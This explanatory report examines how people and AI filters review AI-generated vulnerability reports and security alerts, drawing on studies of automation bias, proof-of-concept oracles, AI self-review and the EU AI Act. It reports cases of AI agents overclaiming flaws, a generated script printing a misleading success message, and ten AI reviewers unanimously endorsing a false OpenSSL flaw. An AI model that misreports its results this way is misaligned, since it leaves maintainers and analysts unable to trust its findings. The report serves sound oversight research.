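Ranking the findings before review can reduce the number of reviews needed to find most of the real flaws. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (Ni, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. An analysis tool had flagged places where an attacker's input might reach a function that runs commands or code. The tool could confirm some of these as flaws by building a working attack, and people had to inspect the rest.

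The researchers trained several models to predict which reports described exploitable flaws. They tested the models on 119 reports that the tool had not been able to confirm, 67 of which were exploitable. To find 90% of the exploitable flaws, a reviewer would have to inspect an expected 107 reports in random order, but only 74 in the order set by the best model, a small language model trained on similar reports. At Elastic's 30 to 60 minutes per report, avoiding those 33 inspections would save roughly 16 to 33 hours.

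Even a perfect ranking would require 61 inspections, because more than half of the reports were exploitable. Ranking could save much more when real threats are rare. In the example of 1,000 emails with 120 attacks, finding 90% of the attacks takes about 900 reviews in random order and 108 with a perfect ranking. The Node.js reviewer read a quarter of the false alarms before reaching the 90% target. If an email ranking did equally well, the reviewer would read 108 attacks and 220 harmless emails, or 328 in total.

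It is uncertain whether a ranking would do that well on other data. Ni and colleagues used reports from one tool. Two of the researchers labelled the unconfirmed reports by hand, so some labels may be wrong. Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab and the US National Science Foundation funded the work.

Ranking also does not determine when a team should stop reviewing. After 74 inspections, the reviewer would have found about one flaw for every 1.2 reports read. About six of the remaining 45 reports would be exploitable, so finding each further flaw would require reading an average of 7.5 reports. If the team closed those 45 reports unread, it would miss about six vulnerabilities. Checking a random sample from the bottom of the list would give some warning if the ranking had started to fail.

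### The price of a missed attack

More review is worthwhile as long as the attacks it stops would have cost more than the extra reviewing and the extra false alarms. In the email example, suppose the agent's "malicious" verdicts stand, and analysts review only the 880 emails that it called harmless, with the verdicts shown. They would spend about 26 hours, catch 13 attacks and raise 120 false alarms. Each attack caught would cost two hours of review and about nine false alarms, so the review pays for itself if:

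cost of a missed attack > 2 × cost of an hour + 9 × cost of a false alarm

If an analyst's hour costs $60 and each false alarm takes half an hour to resolve, the threshold is about $400. About two-thirds of that comes from the false alarms, so a team that counts only review time would underestimate the cost.

Analysts would catch seven more attacks if the team hid the verdicts, but the team would have to mix the flagged emails back into the queue so that analysts couldn't guess them. This would add 13 hours and 180 false alarms, or about $880 for each additional attack caught. At these prices, the team should skip the 880 emails if an average missed attack costs less than $400, review them with the verdicts shown if it costs between $400 and $880, and hide the verdicts if it costs more.

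The thresholds rise quickly as the agent improves. If the agent missed one-tenth as many attacks and the analysts' habits stayed the same, review by analysts who can see its verdicts would cost about $4,000 per attack caught.

The cost of a miss is the hardest of the three to estimate. Most missed phishing emails probably do no damage, but a few lead to a stolen password and a break-in, so the average depends on events that a single organisation has seldom experienced. An employee who reports an email is already suspicious of it, but may trust it after the team calls it harmless, and colleagues may have received the same message. A team that can't estimate the cost of a miss can still work out what its current practice implies. If it leaves the 880 emails unread at these prices, it is acting as if an average missed attack costs less than $400.

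## Which review procedures help people catch more errors?

Running a proof of concept is probably the most dependable way to expose a false vulnerability report, although a recent test of this method used software and no human reviewers. In studies with people, other procedures reduced over-reliance on AI. Participants in a food task relied on the AI too much less often when they had to wait for its answer, ask for it, or judge the case first. Over-reliance also fell in a maze task when the AI's explanations were quick to check. Nobody knows whether these procedures would work as well for security analysts.

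### Running a proof of concept

A reviewer who has a proof of concept can run it and see whether the predicted effect occurs, rather than having to decide from a written report whether an argument about code is correct. The reviewer does not have to follow every step of the reasoning, and confident wording cannot change the result. The three participants in Basque's experiment who repeated an invented buffer overflow had no way to run the program.

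*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check for web applications. An AI agent tries to exploit a suspected flaw, and a separate program called the effect oracle, rather than the agent, checks whether it succeeded. Before the attempt, the researchers plant random secret values in the application, for example in a file that outsiders should not be able to read. The agent submits what it obtained, and the oracle compares this with the secret and returns only whether they match.

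The oracle can recognise eight effects, including a change to a particular database record and access to an administrator-only page. It runs on a different machine from the agent. For some effects, the application sends the oracle a signal, which the agent cannot fake because it cannot reach the channels that carry these signals.

The agents were poor at judging whether their own exploits had worked. Oke and colleagues tested them on 339 small artificial programs, 129 of which were vulnerable. Without the oracle, 42% of the full system's claims were correct, compared with 19% for a simpler agent with the same tools. With the oracle, the figure was 100% by construction, because the system then reports only what the oracle has confirmed.

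A maintainer could do the same by hand. They would put their own secret in a test installation, run the reporter's script, and check whether the secret comes out. A reporter who invents output, as one did with a fictitious debugger session for curl, cannot know the secret. Even a genuine script can mislead a reviewer who reads only its messages. One script ULYSSES generated prints a success message when the web page returns its ordinary reply, which a harmless request would also produce. The oracle ignored that message and checked for the effect of the attack.

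A missing proof is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Oke and colleagues also collected 25 known vulnerabilities in real web applications. ULYSSES proved ten of them when it had facts from a public advisory, such as the type of flaw and the affected component. Without that information, it proved four. A reviewer who rejected every report without a proof would have discarded 15 of the 25 real flaws even when ULYSSES had the advisory facts. In one failure, the agent found the faulty code but was misled by a protective component used elsewhere in the program. The researchers ran each condition only once per application, so repeat runs could easily give different counts.

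A much larger search also produced proofs for only a minority of its findings. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a scan of the Linux kernel in which its model GPT-5.5-Cyber identified hundreds of issues and automatically produced working demonstrations for 32 of them. The rest may include both mistakes and real flaws that are hard to trigger, so bounty rules that demand proof could reject real flaws.

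Any particular test will also miss some kinds of flaws. ULYSSES cannot confirm cross-site scripting, denial of service (making a system unavailable) or memory errors, because its oracle checks for other effects. A different test can detect many memory errors by watching for a crash, but not every crash is a security flaw. curl's team classed most of OSS Scanner's reproducible findings as ordinary bugs. A proof that reads a planted secret is stronger evidence of a security flaw than a crash, because it shows something an attacker would gain.

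A proof can also succeed for the wrong reason. The oracle detects that the secret leaked, but not which flaw leaked it, so a report could name the wrong part of the program and still pass. When ULYSSES had a specific flaw to prove, Oke and colleagues added a check that the successful request matched the reported one.

Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts that producing a proof used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work, but "now it's just a prompt or two". The reviewer still has to spend time installing the right version, configuring it and isolating the machine in case the stranger's code is harmful. Reporters can do some of this work themselves. Tong's report of the High-severity curl flaw in September included a Docker image, which is a packaged copy of a program and the environment it needs, so the team could reproduce the problem without rebuilding the setup.

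Oke and colleagues estimate from a sample that about half of the 1,560 advisories GitHub reviewed and published in May 2026 lacked a proof. Alert verdicts have no close equivalent to such a proof, since an analyst can repeat a database query but cannot repeat last night's login to see who was behind it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers commit to an answer first, they have to look at the evidence at least once. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea and two similar ones. They analysed results from 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

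Some participants worked without the AI, and others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The remaining participants used one of three designs that the researchers call cognitive forcing:

- **Update:** they answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** they saw the suggestion after 30 seconds.
- **On demand:** they saw it only if they clicked a button.

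Each person tried two of the designs in the study. The table gives the results for choosing the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who used cognitive forcing found the right ingredient more than three times as often, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports making people pause or commit, but it does not show that judging first works better than the other designs.

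Cognitive forcing also did not improve overall accuracy, because the loss on the AI's correct answers roughly cancelled out the gain on its errors. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. For the other three-quarters, the averages in the table imply that people were right about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% with cognitive forcing.

That balance would be worse with a more accurate AI. If the AI were wrong in only 5% of cases and both effects stayed the same size, cognitive forcing would add about one correct answer per 100 cases and lose nearly five. The five-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded averages and could be due to chance. A security team might still accept this trade if the extra correct answers were on real attacks and the lost ones were on false alarms.

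On a five-point scale, users rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with cognitive forcing, 3.78 with immediate suggestions and 3.13 with no AI. The difference between the first two scores was not statistically significant, but users found the forcing designs significantly more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A SOC that chooses its review screen by asking analysts which one they prefer may therefore choose one that lets more errors through.

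With cognitive forcing, the share of people who got both choices right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding mental work and from 3% to 6% among the others. The smaller rise could be chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient to remove, so the procedure still helped people who don't enjoy such work.

In a SOC, judging first would take nearly as much time as working without the AI, and the analyst would then have to resolve the disagreements. The control group in Microsoft's phishing trial, which never saw the agent's verdicts, provides a rough estimate of their number. In the earlier example of 1,000 emails, an agent with 80% precision and recall makes 48 errors. Analysts who judged like the control group would disagree with it on about 350 emails, and the agent would be wrong on about 32 of those, which is two-thirds of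 its errors. Analysts would have to re-examine about 11 emails to find each error. Those who know their own company's mail would probably disagree wrongly less often than the outsiders in the trial.

### Explanations and confidence displays

Explanations meant to help people spot an AI's errors can also persuade them that the AI is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

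Whether an explanation helps reviewers catch errors may depend on how much work it saves them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will skip it and accept the AI's answer. Explanations should help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

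Across five studies, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's chosen exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong answers. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving a maze of that size. When the AI gave the same route in words, as a long list of left and right turns, people accepted wrong answers about as often as they did with no explanation.

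The researchers then made the mistakes more obvious by colouring the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong answer. But software that can colour the route this way has already detected the error, so it could reject the answer without human review. The result shows that people will use a clear sign of an error, but this helps only if something can produce that sign.

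A written argument for a phishing verdict resembles the list of lefts and rights, because the analyst has to check each statement against the email. A link to the decisive log entry is closer to the highlighted route. The comparison is limited because every wrong route in the experiment contained a visible break, while an AI can support a wrong verdict with genuine but irrelevant evidence, as the university SOC's Companion did with the malware sample.

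Paying people more for correct answers also helped. In one of the maze studies, 114 people earned one cent per correct answer in half of the session and 50 cents in the other half. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers at the higher rate. A SOC that judges its analysts mainly by how many tickets they close may weaken any benefit from better explanations, because it rewards them for not checking the AI's answers.

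There is less evidence that showing the AI's confidence helps people catch errors. One group in the food experiment saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was uncertain, but their results did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the explanation. A percentage may have little effect if people cannot tell which part of the answer is doubtful.

In a simulated SOC, Malamas and Koutras (2026, *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*) found that participants accepted an AI's recommendations more often when it phrased them assertively and less often when it hedged. Frequent high-confidence alerts also led participants to accept recommendations more automatically. The study is closer to security work than tasks involving meals or mazes, but the evidence is thin. The researchers' description of the participants does not say how many there were, and not all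 were SOC analysts. The researchers also compare people who saw an AI error early with people who did not, although they write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order.

None of these experiments tested whether a current language model's doubts match its mistakes on security findings.

### Planting errors in the queue

Airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work. The X-ray machine occasionally inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. Once the screener has decided, the machine shows that the threat was fake and records whether the screener caught it. This gives the airport a detection rate for each screener, and screeners see threats more often than they would in real bags alone.

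Practice of this kind could reduce the errors people make when targets are rare. In further experiments, reported in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped, while several other remedies failed. People kept a better threshold for reporting a target when they went back to rare ones. The participants were laboratory volunteers who practiced in separate blocks, so this is only indirect evidence that scattering fake threats through real work would help.

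SOCs could plant wrong AI verdicts in the same way. Microsoft's trial did this, but the quality schemes that Expel, InfoGuard and Intezer describe rely on samples of real cases. Many companies send fake phishing emails to employees or hire testers to attack their networks, but those exercises measure whether staff notice an attack, not whether an analyst overrules an AI that has dismissed one. There appears to be no published catch rate for wrong verdicts planted in a SOC's live queue.

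Planting errors among the verdicts would let a team measure an analyst's catch rate, which is hard to do with ordinary sampling. Suppose an analyst reviews 1,000 verdicts a month and five are wrong. Even if the team later identified all five, they would be too few to estimate the catch rate well. With 20 planted errors, an analyst who catches 11 has a measured rate of 55%, with a 95% range of about 34% to 74%. That is too imprecise to rank individuals, but combining 200 results from ten analysts would narrow the range for the group's rate to about seven points either way. Planting would also make wrong verdicts five times as common, at 25 in about 1,000, which gives the analyst more reason to look for them.

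Reviewing 20 extra test cases a month would take only 36 minutes, assuming 1.8 minutes each, the time analysts in Microsoft's trial spent on each email the agent had labeled harmless. The system must reveal each test as soon as the analyst decides, to prevent side effects such as the analyst blocking a real supplier because of a planted alarm.

Realistic test cases are hard to make, and if analysts can recognise the planted ones, the measured catch rate will be too high. Old attacks that the AI missed would make better tests than correct verdicts that someone has reversed, because they preserve whatever caused the AI's mistake. Teams would need fresh examples regularly, since analysts remember striking cases and attackers change their methods.

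### Expert review before disclosure

Another approach is to have specialists remove the errors before the findings reach the people responsible for the software. In June 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, which pairs security engineers with open-source projects. The engineers search the code with OpenAI's models and review every finding by hand before sending it to the maintainers. According to OpenAI, they take these steps:

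1. Reproduce the evidence.
2. Compare the finding with the project's documentation and threat model, which states what attackers the software should withstand.
3. Remove duplicates.
4. Reassess the severity.
5. Decide which confirmed flaws to fix first, and write patches.

The second step targets real bugs mislabelled as vulnerabilities, the most common mistake in curl's recent AI reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that without guidance the models rated everything as critical. General instructions for filtering out false positives helped only to a limited extent, while security documentation from pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library, was "dramatically effective". A project can write down its threat model once and give it to both the AI and the human reviewer, so this may be one of the easier improvements to make. Trail of Bits does not report error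 rates with and without the documentation.

In its first week, the programme covered 19 projects. The engineers submitted 64 pull requests (proposed code changes), and maintainers accepted 37 of them. The engineers also filed 51 public issues, 19 of which were already closed with a fix, and reported other problems privately. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python web library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of a private report.

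These figures cover only the findings that passed review. OpenAI writes that its models produce "a high volume of false positives", but neither company has said how many findings the engineers rejected. Without that number and an independent check of the accepted findings, nobody can calculate the engineers' catch rate or compare it with a maintainer's. Both companies also have an interest in the programme's success, since OpenAI sells the models and Trail of Bits sells security work.

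By early November, Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* listed 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. Projects had merged patches for 472 of them (23%), another 207 patches were waiting for acceptance, and 1,376 issues had no patch yet. These counts suggest that fixing has fallen behind finding, even with specialists writing patches. The 23% doesn't measure precision, because a finding can be correct even if no patch has been merged.

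The page also quotes maintainers. One said the findings were all correct and had realistic threat levels, whereas other AI reports were usually right about the bug but almost always wrong about the project's security model. Another found the proofs of concept excellent for verification. The company chose these quotations, so they may not be typical of the 72 projects. Curl, one of the first participants, had a more mixed experience. By 12 June, its team had treated only one of the engineer's 22 issues as a vulnerability, though the engineer may not have claimed that all 22 were vulnerabilities.

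This kind of review depends on people who are in short supply. Trail of Bits offers each project one engineer for a full week. With an average of about 29 reported issues per codebase, a 40-hour week would leave about 1.4 hours to find each issue, check it and work on a patch. Dozens of engineers took part in the first week, far more than most open-source projects could hire.

Expert review also saves maintainers work only if they trust the expert enough not to repeat it. Filippo Valsorda, a former head of security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that the bottleneck is now deciding which potential flaws are real. He thinks outside researchers can't help much with that decision unless the maintainers already trust them. Patch the Planet's engineers start by talking to each project about its needs and past reviews, which may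 help build trust. A stranger who sends an equally careful report will probably still have to wait while the maintainers check it themselves.

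## Can a second AI do the checking?

A second AI can remove most false findings before anyone reads them, but in tests it has usually also rejected some real vulnerabilities. In the common design, one model proposes a finding, another tries to refute it, and a person reviews the remaining findings. The person may still catch a false finding that the second model lets through, but never sees a real flaw that it rejects.

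### Elastic's triage system

Elastic's system for triaging vulnerability reports follows this design fairly closely. It handles only the reports that HackerOne's AI has marked for validation. Claude, a model from Anthropic, then analyses each report in eight stages:

1. Summarise what the reporter claims.
2. Decide whether it is a security issue or a misunderstanding of the product.
3. Work out who could realistically carry out the attack, and whether it would give them anything they don't already have.
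4. Check that Elastic still supports the affected product and version.
5. Score the severity.
6. Decide whether software could reproduce the problem automatically.
7. Recommend reproducing it, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it or asking for more information.
8. Re-examine the analysis for bias, such as undue influence from the reporter's wording.

Elastic calls the third stage the most important. It also gives the model rules about Elastic's products, because many reported flaws are features working as intended. For example, several products send requests to other servers by design, and Elastic counts this as a vulnerability only if someone gets around a restriction or triggers a request without the necessary rights.

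A separate adversarial review then challenges every conclusion. About 70% of reports are rejected at this point. If the analysis recommends reproducing the problem, a second virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) installs Elastic's products and follows the reporter's steps. Each machine shuts down after 30 minutes. Because the two machines are separate, a hostile script cannot easily reach the one that holds the report data. The system posts its result as an internal comment, and an engineer makes the final decision.

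A typical report costs about $2 to process with AI. At $60 an hour, an engineer's 30 to 60 minutes would cost $30 to $60. But Elastic saves that money only if the engineer checks less after reading the AI's result, so that result needs to be accurate.

In a test on 764 reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time and disagreed on about 115 reports. The 85% figure doesn't show how many of those the system wrongly accepted and how many it wrongly rejected. They could all be reports that the engineers had rejected and the system accepted, which would add roughly 57 to 115 hours of unnecessary review. They could also all be valid reports that the system dismissed, or any mixture of the two.

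A tool can also have a high agreement rate because most of the reports are bad. At curl, 15% of bug bounty reports up to spring 2025 described real vulnerabilities, so a tool that rejected every report would have agreed with the team 85% of the time. Elastic's 764 reports may have included a larger share of valid ones, which would make its 85% agreement rate a better result than the same rate at curl.

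Agreement with engineers also differs from accuracy, because engineers make mistakes. If they wrongly accepted or rejected 5% of the reports, the system's accuracy could have been anywhere from 80%, if it repeated all of their mistakes, to 90%, if it repeated none.

The system likely repeats some of the engineers' mistakes. Elastic tuned its rules on the full collection of more than 3,300 reports, which presumably includes the 764 used to test it. The system also compares its recommendations with past decisions on similar reports. If engineers had wrongly dismissed one kind of flaw for years, a system that did the same would score well. A stronger test would use new reports and have engineers decide before they see the AI's comment. Someone else would then re-examine the disagreements and a sample of the agreements.

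### Real flaws lost in filtering

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) measured both kinds of filtering error. They gave three coding agents (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent) alerts from static-analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, and asked the agents to decide which alerts were false. Each agent was tested with three models from 2025.

The main test used the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, of which 1,415 contain a deliberate vulnerability. Four conventional tools together flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 harmless programs (98%). The best filter, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, reduced that share to 6%. But when the researchers gave it 1,411 of the vulnerable programs, it dismissed 314 (22%) as false alarms.

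A person reviewing the surviving findings would have a much easier job, because about 93% of them would be real. But even a perfect reviewer could not recover the 314 vulnerabilities that the filter had removed.

The losses depended heavily on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Insecure cookie setting | 50.0% |
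| Trust boundary violation (mixing trusted and untrusted data) | 77.1% |
| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing (an unsafe way to fingerprint data) | 84.5% |

For the first three types, the agent could often trace an attacker's input through the code to the place where it did harm. To identify weak encryption, the agent had to judge whether an algorithm was strong enough for its purpose, and it sometimes dismissed such flaws as departures from best practice. A team could therefore let a filter like this one close injection alerts but send encryption alerts to a person. The team would not see the need for this from an overall error rate.

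Xiong and Zhang also tested the filters on 50 alerts from real Java projects. The OpenHands results show how much the choice of model matters. The totals differ because some runs did not finish.

| Model used with OpenHands | False alarms removed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

GPT-5 removed the most false alarms, but it also dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws. The sample is small, and one researcher labelled nearly all of it, so the exact rates are uncertain.

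A third test gave much better results. On 50 alerts from recent C and C++ projects, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 removed 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of 28 real problems. The task was probably easier, though, because at least 12 of the false alarms concerned variables that the tool had wrongly reported as unused, which an agent can check by searching for the variable's name. Investigation clearly helped, since the same model recognised only eight of the 22 false alarms when given all the files the agent had opened but just one chance to answer.

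Filters can also lose real flaws because of how tools group alerts. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied a scanner that combines several detections on a web page into one alert. If a model rejects the alert because one detection is false, any real flaws in the group are lost too. With the best settings for judging whole alerts, the system removed 43% of the false positives and reported 52% of the real flaws in the test. Judging each detection separately raised those figures to 48% and 62%. The test covered two applications built for security training, so the rates may not apply to ordinary websites.

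### When a model reviews its own findings

Newer models also discard real findings, including their own. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had models search about 150 files of software that companies use in production. Each model then reviewed its own findings in a new session and rejected those it judged false.

The researchers traced the reports that 12 models rejected over two runs each. Of the 1,232 reports that the models had explicitly rejected, later review found that 680 (55%) were right and had been rejected by mistake, 541 were wrong and 11 were uncertain.

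Many of the rejected reports duplicated findings that the model had kept. If each problem is counted once per run, the models kept 3,979 real findings and lost 455, or about 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol kept about 98% of its real findings, while one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept about 77%.

Self-review also let errors through. Across all 24 configurations in the wider study, 5.5% to 34.5% of the security findings that passed self-review were false or could not be confirmed.

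AI helped establish the ground truth behind these figures. A model from a different family reviewed the rejected findings, and any new finding needed a working proof of concept before it counted as real. The software's maintainers did not judge the findings. The totals also include ordinary bugs, and Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that maintainers might treat some of the supposed vulnerabilities as acceptable risks. The 455 lost findings are real problems in the code by this standard, but not all of them are vulnerabilities.

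### The OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

Adding more AI reviewers does not help much if they all make the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AI agents reported that OpenSSL was vulnerable to a Bleichenbacher attack, in which an attacker sends many altered copies of an encrypted message. If the program's responses reveal which copies have valid padding (filler bytes in a fixed format), the attacker can gradually recover the contents of the original message.

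The agents wrongly assumed that valid padding would always give OpenSSL the real key to the message, and so lead to a different response from invalid padding. This is true of the original message, but when an altered copy happens to have valid padding, OpenSSL gets a wrong key. Decryption then fails just as it does with invalid padding, so the attacker learns nothing.

The reviewers assigned to challenge the claim all endorsed it. Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with wrong keys returned identical values, which refuted the claim.

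Agarwal writes in some places that more than 80 agents endorsed the flaw and in others that ten dedicated reviewers did. The larger number seems to be for the whole OpenSSL campaign, so ten is probably the better count of agents that examined this claim closely.

Even 80 endorsements could be weak evidence if the reviewers share a mistaken assumption. Suppose 10 of 100 reported flaws are real, and a model endorses nine of the real ones and 18 of the 90 false ones, so a third of its endorsements are correct. If ten reviewers made independent mistakes at that rate, almost no false flaw would get ten endorsements. But if they all endorse the same nine real flaws, and half of each reviewer's 18 mistakes come from the shared assumption, nine false flaws also get unanimous support, and only half of the unanimous endorsements are correct. Adding 70 more reviewers with the same assumption would not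 change this.

Human reviewers can also miss the same attacks as each other, but copies of one model probably do so more often because they have the same training. Different models also share errors. Agarwal cites Kim and colleagues, who found that when two language models are both wrong, they agree about 60% of the time. More capable models shared more errors.

Agarwal's later procedure is meant to make the reviewers less likely to make the same mistakes. Some agents argue for a flaw while others try to refute it, and some of the opponents see the claim but not the argument for it. A model from another company then criticises the claims that remain. Agarwal also required an actual test of security findings where one is possible.

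Over 31 days and seven targets, this process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. The other company's model rejected only about five, or 3% of the candidates, but all of those had passed the earlier stages. One person ran the campaign and changed the procedure along the way, so the results cannot show which part helped most.

There is some evidence that different models miss different vulnerabilities. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, the models found 265 vulnerabilities between them, of which 38 were found by only one model. The best model found 160 in two runs. The study tested searching for vulnerabilities, so it gives only indirect support for using a different model as a reviewer.

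### False assurances from a tool

A reviewing model can also go wrong by accepting reassuring evidence without checking it. *Trusting the Tool*, an October 2026 study, tested this with 11 model configurations from four vendors. The models had to decide whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable, and they received notes from a static-analysis tool to help. The researchers had falsified some of these notes to say that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

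The table shows the results for one model, deepseek-chat. Both comparisons use true and false notes about the same operations in the code.

| Function and false note | Correct verdicts with true notes | Correct verdicts with false notes | Answers that disputed the false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable function, false assurance | 75% | 64% | 28% |
| Fixed function, false alarm | 67% | 79% | 80% |

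False alarms made this model more accurate. When told that a check was missing, it looked for the check and usually found one. Being told that the check was there could lead it to skip that search. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations, but false assurances did in four of the seven models that the researchers added to confirm the pattern. In those four, detection of real flaws fell by 13 to 19 percentage points.

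When asked only to verify the notes, Deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could recognise most of them when it checked. The students in Skitka's flight task seem to have made a similar mistake by not checking the gauges.

People were less likely to accept an AI's mistakes when they judged a case before seeing its answer, but a similar procedure did little for deepseek-chat. In an exploratory test, when the model audited the code before seeing the notes, its accuracy rose by five points on notes that gave false assurances, and it made slightly better use of true notes.

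Rewording the notes did not reliably improve accuracy. In the first test, presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. On new functions, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance.

Putting the verification in a separate step worked better. The researchers first had the model compare each note with the code, then asked for a verdict in a second request that listed the notes the code contradicted. On functions they had not used before, deepseek-chat's accuracy when given false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. Qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, but that could be chance. The method doubles the number of requests.

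The same weakness could affect a model that reviews another model's report. If the first model reports that the program validates all input, the reviewer might accept this and dismiss a real flaw. This is an extrapolation from the study, which used notes from an analysis tool and showed the models one function at a time. Even so, a pipeline should probably verify the reasons for calling code safe at least as carefully as the reasons for calling it vulnerable.

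### People working with an AI critic

In 2024, OpenAI tested paid reviewers working with CriticGPT, a model trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Together they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The people seem to have contributed mainly by removing false criticisms. The experiment covered programming mistakes in general, so it is only partial evidence about security findings.

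Later results from security work are less encouraging. The three participants in Basque's experiment who repeated an invented buffer overflow also had a model pointing out supposed flaws. Unlike them, an engineer using Elastic's system can read the result of an attempt to reproduce the flaw, which should make an invented one easier to reject.

People may be more useful for correcting an AI critic's wrong rejections. During Agarwal's campaign, the agents unanimously rejected a flaw in lcms2, a library that manages colours in images. They argued that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes and had no plausible way to deliver it. Agarwal overrode the rejection. A separate agent, assigned to search for other ways to trigger the flaw, found one that needed only 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw became a CVE entry.

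Agarwal lists overruling false rejections among the decisions that still need a person. The critics were more helpful with severity, which AI findings tend to overstate. They lowered the severity score in eight of the nine cases Agarwal measured.

A team's random checks of closed cases should include findings that an AI filter has discarded, because a person can overrule a rejection only after seeing it.

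## Who has to check, and do such rules work?

EU law requires human oversight of some AI systems, but probably not of most security tools. Bug bounty programmes and open-source projects have started requiring reporters to check AI findings before submitting them. There appear to be no published figures on whether either kind of rule leads people to catch more errors.

### What the AI Act requires

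Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

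Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate, and awareness of automation bias may achieve little on its own. The students in Skitka's flight task knew the computer could be wrong but still followed 65% of its wrong instructions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, doubts that authorities can easily enforce a duty to enable awareness. It also argues that the Act, by focusing on suppliers, does too little about design and working conditions that cause the bias. In a SOC, for example, the employer decides how many alerts each analyst handles, and the tool's supplier has little control over that. The Act does require organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people, but a trained analyst can still have too many alerts.

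The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. How well the rule works depends largely on how organisations interpret "separately". In the hospital studies, double-checks did not reduce errors when the second nurse already had information from the first.

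### Are security tools covered?

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity or water supply, but Recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from that category. A recital explains a law and guides how courts and authorities read it, but does not create duties itself.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page describes an AI system, closely resembling a SOC tool, that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions. The Commission places this system outside the high-risk category. Article 14 would therefore not apply to it, even if a wrong AI verdict led an analyst to dismiss a real attack that then caused a serious blackout.

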